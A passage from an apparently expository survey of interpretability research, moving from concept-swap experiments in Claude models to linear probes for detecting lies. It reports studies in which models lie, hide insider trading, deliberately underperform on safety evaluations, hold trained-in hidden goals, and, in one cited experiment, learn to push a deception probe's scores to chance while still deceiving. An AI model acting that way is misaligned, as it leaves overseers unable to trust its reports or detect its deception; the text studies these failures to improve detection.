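The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ of $V$ gives the two amounts $c$ even if the directions overlap, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap subtracts 2.5 units along the "spider" direction and adds 2.5 along the "ant" direction. The part of the activation perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

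Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When the intermediate concept, spider, is swapped for another inside the model, it answers "6". Across 50 similar two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "spider" direction might already contain some "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without any second step. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this by also swapping the answers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then its number of legs.

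Nanda reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, except that on some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. This could mean that, when asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model combines a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and never identifies France as a separate step. Nanda thinks this is unlikely to be true in general, given the results on Claude, but the test has to be repeated for each kind of question.

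The same swap changes a planned rhyme. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude writes "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already shows "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swap "fight" for "light", the line ends in "morning light" instead. The model writes the word before the rhyme first, so its change from "coming" to "morning" is much better evidence of planning than seeing "fight" in the lens early. With a single couplet, though, it is hard to rule out that "light" makes "morning" more likely by association. Because the researchers made the swap at every position, the result also doesn't show whether the model chose the rhyme once and stored it in keys and values or worked it out again at each word.

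Another experiment in the same work does show that the model stores information for later use. The researchers told Claude that they might have injected a thought and asked what it was. They added the direction for "lightning" only at the tokens of the user's message. Claude answered "lightning" without using the word earlier in its reply, and similar injections worked in most trials. The reply's tokens start from their own embeddings, so the information can only have reached them through the keys and values of earlier tokens. Switching off the 1% of middle-layer heads that best pass on such directions cut the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off random heads did not reduce it.

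Later positions keep only some of this material. As Claude read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words so far appeared in the lens at any comma, however long the list became. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, almost all of them appeared, including some Claude had not read yet. Dehaene and Naccache therefore suspect that the 25 or so active directions represent far fewer separate ideas. A word that drops out of the lens is still available to the model because the keys and values at its own position remain.

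### Readable in every task, used in some

The researchers gave Claude short passages without naming the language, followed by different tasks. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
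| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages in various languages, answers to questions about the language changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the other two tasks hardly changed. The name of the language still appeared in the lens about equally often in all three tasks. An observer who saw "Spanish" in the lens while Claude was continuing the text could correctly infer the language, but it would be a mistake to conclude that this direction was steering Claude's choice of words.

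The swap did not change the passage itself, so Claude could still get the language from there through attention. The experiment shows only that fluent continuation doesn't depend on the direction for the word "Spanish" at the question tokens. It may still depend on such a direction elsewhere.

A model can also use a feature that the lens doesn't show. For example, no number words appeared in the lens while Claude was using its character count to break lines. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break, which is unsurprising because there was almost nothing to swap. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The network had the count in each case, but number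 words appeared in the lens only when the question required them.

Even for one concept, the parts of an activation that are easiest to find may not be the ones that affect the answer. The researchers averaged activations to get a probe direction for each intermediate concept in 90 two-step questions, then split each direction into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part made up about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the relevant word directions at their original values, swapping the remainder changed the answer 6% of the time. Most of the remainder's effect had come from later layers turning it back into word directions.

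### When an intervention fails

A successful swap shows that later computation responds to a direction in that context, but researchers can test whether the model depends on the direction by removing it. When they removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero in the most severe version, while sentiment classification was barely affected. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

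A failed swap is harder to interpret. The researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that asked for various facts about it. The answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present, especially with numbers. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the directions for number words may not be the ones it uses.

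Nanda expects such errors to matter more when researchers intervene on activations than when they read them. An imprecise direction can still put the right word at the top of a list, but removing it removes only part of the concept, and pushing activations further along it to compensate also adds more of whatever else the direction contains. A strong enough push can create activations that never occur in normal use, so researchers compare its effects with those of equally large pushes in random directions.

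Like Riggs's deletion test, even a precise removal can fail to show that the model uses a feature, because the model may need only a second copy at another position. Researchers can remove both copies only if they know where the second one is.

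## What a lie requires inside the network and how probes detect it

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false when making it. Everyday usage usually also requires an intention to deceive. Under the paper's definition, lying involves both asserting a statement and believing it to be false. The assertion is in the transcript, but the belief, if the model has one, can only be in the activations.

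### Belief, goal and answer

A model that lies only on some occasions also needs something that determines when it lies. Suppose it answers yes-or-no questions. Let $b$ be $+1$ if the model represents the statement in question as true and $-1$ if it represents it as false. Let $g$ be $+1$ if its goal is an honest answer and $-1$ if its goal is a lie. With $+1$ for "yes" and $-1$ for "no", the answer is

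$$y = b \cdot g$$

| Question | Honest goal | Deceptive goal |
|---|---|---|
| Is Tokyo in Japan? | Yes | No |
| Is Tokyo in China? | No | Yes |

This is XOR again, so the network needs a non-linear step to combine the belief and the goal. A model that always lied would not need $g$, because it could learn the reversed answers.

Researchers train probes for each of the three quantities. They train truth probes on true and false statements to detect $b$, and deception probes on honest and deceptive behaviour, usually to detect $g$. A third kind of probe predicts the answer, $y$. A linear probe can't compute $g$ from $b$ and $y$, because $g = b \cdot y$ is also a product. But the network must represent $g in some form wherever it combines $g$ with $b$, and a linear probe may be able to read that representation directly.

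This is a reason to expect that selective lying leaves a trace in the activations, but not that every lie leaves the same trace. In one conversation $g$ may depend on an instruction to deceive, and in another on a mistake that the model is covering up, and the network doesn't have to represent the two in the same way.

### Errors, planted answers and roles

A model that is mistaken represents a false statement as true, so a good truth probe should not flag the answer when the model asserts it. A model fine-tuned to say the sky is green is a harder case. Cooney and colleagues point out that it may have come to believe this, or it may have learned the answer as a reflex, with no sense of asserting a falsehood. Neither would be a lie under their definition.

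*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) tests the difference between lies and other falsehoods with a detector that does not use activations. The detector classifies the model's replies to unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after a suspect answer. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with planted incorrect ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. But it sometimes raised a false alarm when a prompt had made the model prone to lie but the model had not yet lied. It therefore seems to respond to $g$ more than to the falsehood itself. A truth probe should instead flag the planted answer, even though the model did not choose it. Many lie-detection experiments use planted answers, so their results can depend on whether a probe detects $g$ or falsehood.

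Role-play is also ambiguous. A model playing Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. It may still represent this as false and only be speaking in character, or the role may change what it represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes to study this in *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. Their main comparison, explained in their post *When role playing do models believe what they say*, is between two kinds of statement on the same topics. Both are false by present knowledge, but the historical figure would have believed only one kind. If a probe's readings differ between them, present-day truth can't explain the difference.

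von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid the question by definition. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as its ordinary helpful assistant, whatever role it is playing. Their reason is practical, since a user who reads a falsehood may come to harm whether or not the model was in character. Under this definition, though, a detector can be right about a "lie" that the model, in its role, represents as true.

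### Misleading with true statements

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) argues that a detector of false statements would miss much deception, using an American perjury case as an example. An examiner asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had any Swiss bank accounts, and Bronston replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. The reply was true, but Bronston had also had personal Swiss accounts.

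Berger first tested whether small models can deceive in this way. For each of 97 questions, the models chose among an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that was not false. Asked what hippopotamuses eat, for example, a model could mislead by replying that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When prompted to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B 67 times. Mistral 7B chose it only 22 times, below the one in three expected by chance.

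Berger then trained truth probes on about 6,200 true and false statements, using the outputs of the ten attention heads that best predicted truth. One version saw each statement alone, and the other saw it as the answer to a question. The table shows how often the probes flagged each kind of answer:

| Model | Training text | Misleading | Lie | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement alone | 54% | 84% | 23% |
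| Llama 3.1 8B | Question and answer | 74% | 84% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statement alone | 47% | 84% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Question and answer | 64% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement alone | 57% | 79% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Question and answer | 82% | 65% | 19% |

Probes trained on single statements caught far fewer misleading answers than lies. Training on short dialogues narrowed the gap and reduced false alarms. Many misleading answers don't fit the question, and the dialogue-trained probes may have been detecting that. The Mistral result is hard to trust because its probe correctly classified only 61% of ordinary true and false statements.

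The models in this second experiment were reading prepared answers, not trying to deceive anyone, so the results show how truth probes treat misleading text. They don't show whether a model that is trying to mislead has a deceptive goal that can be read from its activations. If it does, a probe for $g$ could detect that goal even if everything the model said were true.

### The Goldowsky-Dill probes

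Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried to detect such a goal in Llama 3.3 70B. They built on an earlier method that contrasts honest and deceptive instructions:

1. Take a simple fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". Place it in the model's reply after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world. Then place the same fact after an instruction that says "deceptive" instead of "honest".
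2. Record the residual stream at every token of the fact except the last five. At "The blue whale is the", nothing in the reply shows yet whether the statement will be true.
3. Train a logistic regression to predict from one token's activation which instruction came before it.

To score a whole response of $T$ tokens, the detector averages the readings:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (w \cdot h_t + c)$$

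Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and $w$ and $c$ are the probe's weights and offset. Since the reply is the same in both versions, the layers must have added any difference in its activations, but attention could have done this just by copying the word "deceptive" from the instruction.

A second training set used short role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

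In one test, the model acts as a stock trader, trades on an insider tip and conceals this from its manager. In another, it deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

The insider-trading result is the best evidence against mere copying. Nobody in that scenario tells the model to lie, so a probe that detected only the word "deceptive" in an instruction should have failed. The false-positive rate is less reassuring because it was measured on chat unrelated to deception, so it doesn't show how often the probe would flag an honest answer about fraud. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that follow-up work found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play.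 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes promising for monitoring but not good enough as a robust defence.

### A threshold set on tokens instead of responses

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published catch rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The threshold was meant to flag 1% of harmless responses, so it should have been the value that 1% of the responses' average readings exceeded. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and used the value that 1% of the token readings exceeded. When they corrected this, the catch rate on the role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

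The pooled threshold can be too lenient because long responses contribute more tokens than short ones. The direction of the change is still a little surprising, since single tokens vary more than averages, which would tend to make the pooled threshold too strict. Suppose that 97 of 100 harmless responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring below 1, and the other three have five tokens each and average 3, 4 and 5. The short responses contribute far less than 1% of all tokens, so the pooled threshold lies below 1 and all three trigger an alarm. A threshold that flags one response in 100 has to be at least 4, and it misses a deceptive response that averages 2. It is not clear whether short responses caused the problem in this case.

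The correction does not affect the AUROC, so the probe still ranks deceptive responses above honest ones about as well as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported. But a monitor needs a threshold, and at the corrected one it would miss about one in four deceptive responses on this test set, instead of one in 25. According to Cooney and colleagues, the original paper had warned that catch rates changed a lot with small choices, such as which layer to probe.

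### Reading the answer, the belief or the instruction

Even a perfect score doesn't show which of the three quantities a probe detects. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025), models labeled statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false with an instruction to be honest, an instruction to be deceptive, or neither. Llama 3.1 8B correctly labeled 97% of simple affirmative statements without an instruction and 10% with the deceptive one. Mistral 7B still labeled 92% correctly with the deceptive instruction, so not every model complied.

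Long and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the answer each instruction called for. The probes did well under all three instructions, and their accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B. Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the facts and that later layers switch to the opposite word.

That is plausible, but the probes can't confirm it. Each was trained under a single instruction, so $g$ was constant and the required answer was always $b$ or always $-b$. A probe could therefore predict the answer by reading the belief, with its weights reversed if necessary. A more informative test would be to train a probe under the honest instruction and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one. Its readings would stay the same if it read the belief and flip if it read the planned answer.

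The same work compared the average activity of sparse autoencoder features under the three instructions. The deceptive instruction changed this average considerably, mostly in the early and middle layers, while the honest and neutral instructions gave similar results. Since all three conditions used the same statements, the shift reflects the instruction and its effects. The honest instruction also changed the wording but produced no similar shift, so the shift isn't just a response to any change of wording.

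*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) provides more direct evidence that probes can detect the instruction without detecting a lie. Kumar trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using factual questions with honest or deceptive instructions. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" examples may not have contained a lie, because the model answered correctly despite the instruction. In the 27B model, the AUROC was 1.000 for successful lies and 0.998 for these failed ones, so the probe's score does not depend on whether the answer is a lie. The probe might be detecting an intention to deceive that the model didn't carry out, or the instruction itself.

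Kumar also tested whether the probes detect uncertainty rather than lying, since earlier work had found that lying models spread their predictions over more tokens. Controlling for this spread changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, so uncertainty is unlikely to explain the probes' performance.

### Truth under a false persona

One way to rule out the instruction as an explanation is to put true and false answers after the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues did this with 15 personas whose views contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For each persona, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered about 100 questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, both as that persona and as the ordinary assistant.

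If each answer follows the prompt that produced it, a probe can succeed just by recognising the persona. In a second version of the test, von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the persona's prompt. They also built three tests for shortcuts that a probe might have learned:

- **Likelihood:** examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
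- **Persona belief:** the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt doesn't say whether the character will express it.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The false answer uses them, and the true answer uses round brackets.

The table shows how well each probe ranked true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B, as AUROCs:

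| Training data of the probe | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-playing scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
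| Facts plus answers that defy instructions (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on contrasting instructions does worse than guessing when both answers follow the same prompt. We would expect this if the probe mostly measured $g$, which the persona's prompt sets before either answer begins. This failure is serious for a truth detector but less so for a detector of deceptive goals, because the flat-earther may not be trying to deceive anyone.

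In the compliance test, almost every earlier probe scored a correct answer in the wrong brackets as less truthful than a wrong answer in the right brackets. The exception was a probe whose readings were inverted in most of the tests. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn honesty in training as one of many rules to follow, so dishonesty and rule-breaking may produce similar activations.

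They trained their own probe on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical elements. Some training examples included an instruction to always answer incorrectly, followed by either the correct or the incorrect answer, and the labels depended only on whether the answer was true. This separates truth from both compliance with the instruction and the likelihood of the answer. The probe's perfect scores on the shortcut tests are therefore unsurprising, but its score of 0.976 under the shared persona prompt is good evidence that a linear probe can recover the ordinary assistant's view while the model plays someone who rejects it.

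There are probably more shortcuts to find. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three shortcut tests but scored only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

### Changes of style

A probe can also fail because the model's writing style changes. Kumar had the Gemma 3 models give honest and deceptive answers in eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, verse and sarcastic. Probes that had scored 0.998 or more on ordinary answers did much worse on these, and for the largest model they did no better than chance.

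Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUROC recovered to 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. The activations must therefore have contained a usable signal in the unfamiliar styles too, and the original probes failed because their training examples were too uniform. The recovery also removes most of the reason to think larger models are inherently harder to monitor when the style changes.

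This is encouraging for anyone who can collect varied training data. But the honest and deceptive examples still differed in their instructions, so the improved probe may have become better at recognising deceptive instructions across styles rather than at recognising lies.

### Different lies, different directions

Variety in the reason for lying seems to be a harder problem than variety in style. Besides the factual questions, Kumar used role-playing conversations and a set of answers that contradicted the model's own estimated beliefs. In the 27B model, the probes worked almost perfectly on the kind of data they were trained on and poorly elsewhere:

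| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

Reversing the sign of the probe that scored 0.147 would make it a fairly good detector, but someone monitoring a model wouldn't know in advance when to reverse it. Using the best layer for the new data did not help, so a poor choice of layer can't explain the failures.

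Probes limited to the one direction along which the activations varied most reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five such directions reached at least 0.90. Kumar also takes this as decisive evidence against a single direction of deception, but it doesn't rule out a single direction for lies of one kind. The direction of greatest variation need not be the direction of deception, and the ordinary logistic probes, which also use a single direction, reached 0.998 or more. The poor transfer between datasets is much better evidence that no single direction covers all of them.

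Natarajan and colleagues looked for the source of such differences by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the training facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

Researchers wrote instructions for different kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and dishonesty under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The original Goldowsky-Dill instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The single best alternative reached 0.721, while choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797. On questions where the model was under pressure to lie about facts it knew, instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

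The figure of 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers picked the probe for each dataset after seeing its score on that dataset. With many candidates, some would beat the baseline by luck. Tests on synthetic data did suggest that probes matched to a kind of deception often help when that kind is known beforehand. Such probes would suit a company worried about one particular behaviour, but they offer less protection against lies that nobody has thought of.

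Activations often contain the information needed for a better detector. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on Mistral Small 3.1 24B. A logistic probe scored 0.84 when the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself, but only 0.13 when the model denied having hazardous knowledge. Probes trained on these two datasets, reading activations at the end of a follow-up question about deception, reached 1.00 and 0.95. A probe with quadratic terms, which could in principle multiply the model's belief by its answer, did no better on average than the logistic one.

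Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the information in activations that lets a probe detect new kinds of deception. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they trained probes on role-play and tested them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. They reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the training data varied most. A probe trained on the underperformance data reached 0.869 with these directions, compared with 0.606 for the ordinary role-play probe. They then used performance on the new data to select sets of 8 to 15 directions on which a probe trained only on role-play did nearly as well as one trained on the new data.

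The directions that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily were not the ones that transferred. A practical method can't use labels from the new situation, so Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each direction and judge whether it would generalise. This closed 78% of the gap for reports about insider trading, but only 25% for underperformance. A probe may fail on a new kind of lie because training gave more weight to surface details of the old one, even though some available directions would have worked for both.

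### Removing what a probe reads

All these results concern what an observer can read. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the model uses the same information. They took a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 even when the model has instructions to deceive. They then split the probe's reading into contributions from sparse autoencoder features:

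$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. One ranking ordered the features by $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely each aligns with the probe. Another ordered them by how much a tiny change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

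The researchers then removed groups of features at layer 20 and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| In both rankings | 13% to 27%, depending on the number removed |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Removing the features that ranked high only for the probe changed the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared features did. So a feature can have a large effect on the probe's output even if it has little effect on the model's answer.

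However, the title somewhat overstates the evidence. The first ranking ignores $f_i$, so it can put a rarely active feature near the top. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the reading, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 4 adds 1.2. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contributions to the probe's reading, removing them changed 17.6% of answers. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1%, so the direction has a causal effect, though most answers stayed the same without it.

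Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In a test of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", only four changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features affect whether the model says "True" rather than whether it lies.

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026) reports an even weaker link for role-play. When models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families played a European scholar living in 1500, they labelled as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probe readings shifted in the same direction, as if the models had adopted the scholar's beliefs.

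Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. For example, if the persona raised the share of accepted falsehoods from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would undo about 8 of those 60 percentage points. A truth probe at the answer position correlated with what the model said at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

Ghosh concludes that the persona changes the answer mainly through something else in the activations. The failed removal doesn't prove this, because the model could hold a second copy of the truth value elsewhere or represent it in a way that linear directions don't capture. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism. Either way, a shift in a truth probe's output is weak evidence that a model has changed its beliefs and is answering accordingly.

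The result also seems to conflict with that of von Klinski and colleagues, whose probe kept to the ordinary assistant's view under a false persona. Their probe was trained on examples in which the correct answer went against the prompt, so its training penalised following the prompt. An activation may well contain both what the assistant would say and what the persona would say, in which case a "truth probe" reads one or the other depending on its training data. *Still no lie detector for language models* had raised a related doubt about two earlier methods, which failed to generalise in very basic ways. It argues that such methods will probably fail for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs.

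### Detecting a lie without its cause

A monitor can detect a lie without reading the features that produce it. An intention to deceive may leave a trace that, like the scoreboard mentioned earlier, has no effect on the outcome. A probe that reads this trace will catch the lies as long as the trace appears with every lie and rarely otherwise.

Such a probe is reliable only where the trace and the lie occur together. Kumar's transfer tests suggest that the trace may be missing when the model lies for a new reason. Causal tests help to judge this risk, but they can't replace tests on new kinds of lies, because a feature that causes one kind of lie may not contribute to another.

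Training a model to avoid detection is particularly dangerous because, if lying doesn't depend on the trace, training can remove the trace and leave the lying intact. Kumar cites a 2025 experiment in which reinforcement learning reduced a probe's scores to chance while the model continued to give deceptive answers. The experiment tested only the probe the model was trained against, so a new probe trained on the changed activations might have detected the deception.

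## Detecting lies that the text cannot reveal

Many of the lies in these tests contradict facts that a reader could check, such as where Tokyo is. Reading activations would be more useful when the reader has no facts to check the answer against. Suppose a developer has secretly trained a model to favour one company's products, and the model denies this when a user asks. A model with no such goal could give the same answer, word for word.

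### One denial from two models

Two models, $M$ and $M'$, can produce the same transcript $T$ when one is lying and the other is honest. Someone who reads only the text gives it the same score $r(T)$ whichever model wrote it. If every lie in a test is paired with an identical honest transcript, any text reader's AUROC is therefore 0.5. A probe reads the model's activations, $h_M(T)$ or $h_{M'}(T)$, which can differ.

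When different models process the same text, any difference in their activations has to come from the weights. The same-token argument instead kept the token fixed and changed the surrounding text, so any difference had to come from the layers. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the activations depend on both the text and the weights, and someone who reads the text doesn't have the weights.

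A difference in activations doesn't yet show that a probe detects the lie. Two models with different weights process almost any text differently, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the model. Researchers can rule this out by training two models to have different hidden goals and asking each model about both:

| | Denies promoting Bird Labs | Denies assuming the user is a woman |
|---|---|---|
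| **Trained to promote Bird Labs** | lie | honest |
| **Trained to assume the user is a woman** | honest | lie |

The true and false equations had the same pattern. The text reveals only the column and the model's identity only the row, so neither alone is enough to pick out the lies.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) calls a lie that nobody can recognise from the transcript alone an introspective falsehood. If a coding agent tells the user that every test passed when the transcript shows three failures, that is a contextual falsehood.

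Both are what they call knowing falsehoods. A response $r$ contains one if it asserts some statement $s$ for which $\mathrm{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C)$ holds, meaning that the model $M$ believes $s$ to be false given the context $C$ before the response. They accept three kinds of evidence for such a belief:

- The context clearly shows that $s$ is false.
- The model says with high probability that $s$ is false once researchers remove a particular pressure or incentive from the context.
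- The model did well in training that required it to learn that $s$ is false.

The falsehood is contextual if the evidence is of the first kind and introspective otherwise. Like the earlier definition of a lie, this one does not depend on intentions and excludes statements that are true but misleading.

### When the goal never changes

A hidden goal poses another problem if the model has it all the time. Suppose the goal makes the network add the same vector $g$ at every position in every text. The difference between two readings is then

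$$w\cdot(h+g) - w\cdot(h'+g) = w\cdot(h-h')$$

so $g$ cancels, just as the embedding did. Nobody can train a probe for $g$ on this model alone, because it offers no examples without the goal. A copy of the model from before it acquired the goal would provide the contrast, but researchers may not have one.

The goal may not even be detectable in the activations all the time. It could consist of weights that link questions about graphics processors to one company's name, and those weights might have no effect when the model answers a question about soup.

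The same model can give both true and false answers. For example, "I don't favour any company" may be false while "I don't make assumptions about your gender" is true, and researchers can use a probe to compare the two. They can therefore look for falsehood in a model's answers about its goals without finding the goals themselves.

### Finding out what a model believes

Researchers who have trained a goal into a model may still not know whether the model is lying when it denies having that goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the lack of trustworthy examples of deception is the main obstacle to progress on detecting it. They contrast an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs to change what the opponent believes. A model that has learned to answer "No" whenever someone asks about hidden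 goals may be more like the opossum, giving a learned response without intending to change what anyone believes.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains why the kind of lie matters for reading activations. A model that says "No" by reflex need not compute whether the answer is true. But a model that lies only when it is unlikely to get caught, or that invents plausible excuses, probably has to represent the truth it is concealing.

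Smith and colleagues are less sure that even strategic lies share an internal mechanism. They point out that a chess program may often play a certain tactic without having a feature for it, because its search keeps finding moves that happen to fit it. They don't consider this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, but the example shows that consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee a consistent feature for a probe to detect.

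A false statement may also be sincere. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. After the more theatrical prompts of MASK, an honesty benchmark, saying that the role-play was over almost always made it identify as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues conclude that plainly telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was not a lie, and a lie detector would be right not to flag it.

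A model sometimes states in its written reasoning that it is about to lie, which gives researchers a way to label some lies. But if they label only these cases as lies, they count every other lie as honest. They then can't tell whether a detector responds to lies in general or only to those the model has stated in its reasoning.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) encountered the labelling problem on a large scale in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings by asking models a question neutrally and then again under pressure. When another model reviewed the candidate lies with full information, about 25% of the labels changed.

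In one setting, the model learns from examples in the prompt that a star marks the correct answer. It then picks a starred wrong answer and justifies it without mentioning the star. This explanation may not be a lie, though it looks like one, because the part of the computation that writes it may have no information about why the model chose the answer. In that case, a detector would have no concealed belief to find.

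Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lies included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Because the labels are so uncertain, some of the weaker performance on other kinds may be due to the test rather than the models.

### Thirteen models with hidden beliefs

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Many of these organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose statements about itself are also unreliable. Without any special training, it confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models.

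The researchers therefore trained 13 organisms, covering seven hidden behaviours in Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One of the 14 combinations did not lie consistently enough to use. One organism invents citations on AI safety, another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English, and a third assumes that the user is a woman. For each one, they wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected the base model's answers under that prompt, and had another model tidy them up. They then fine-tuned the base model on the answers without the prompt.

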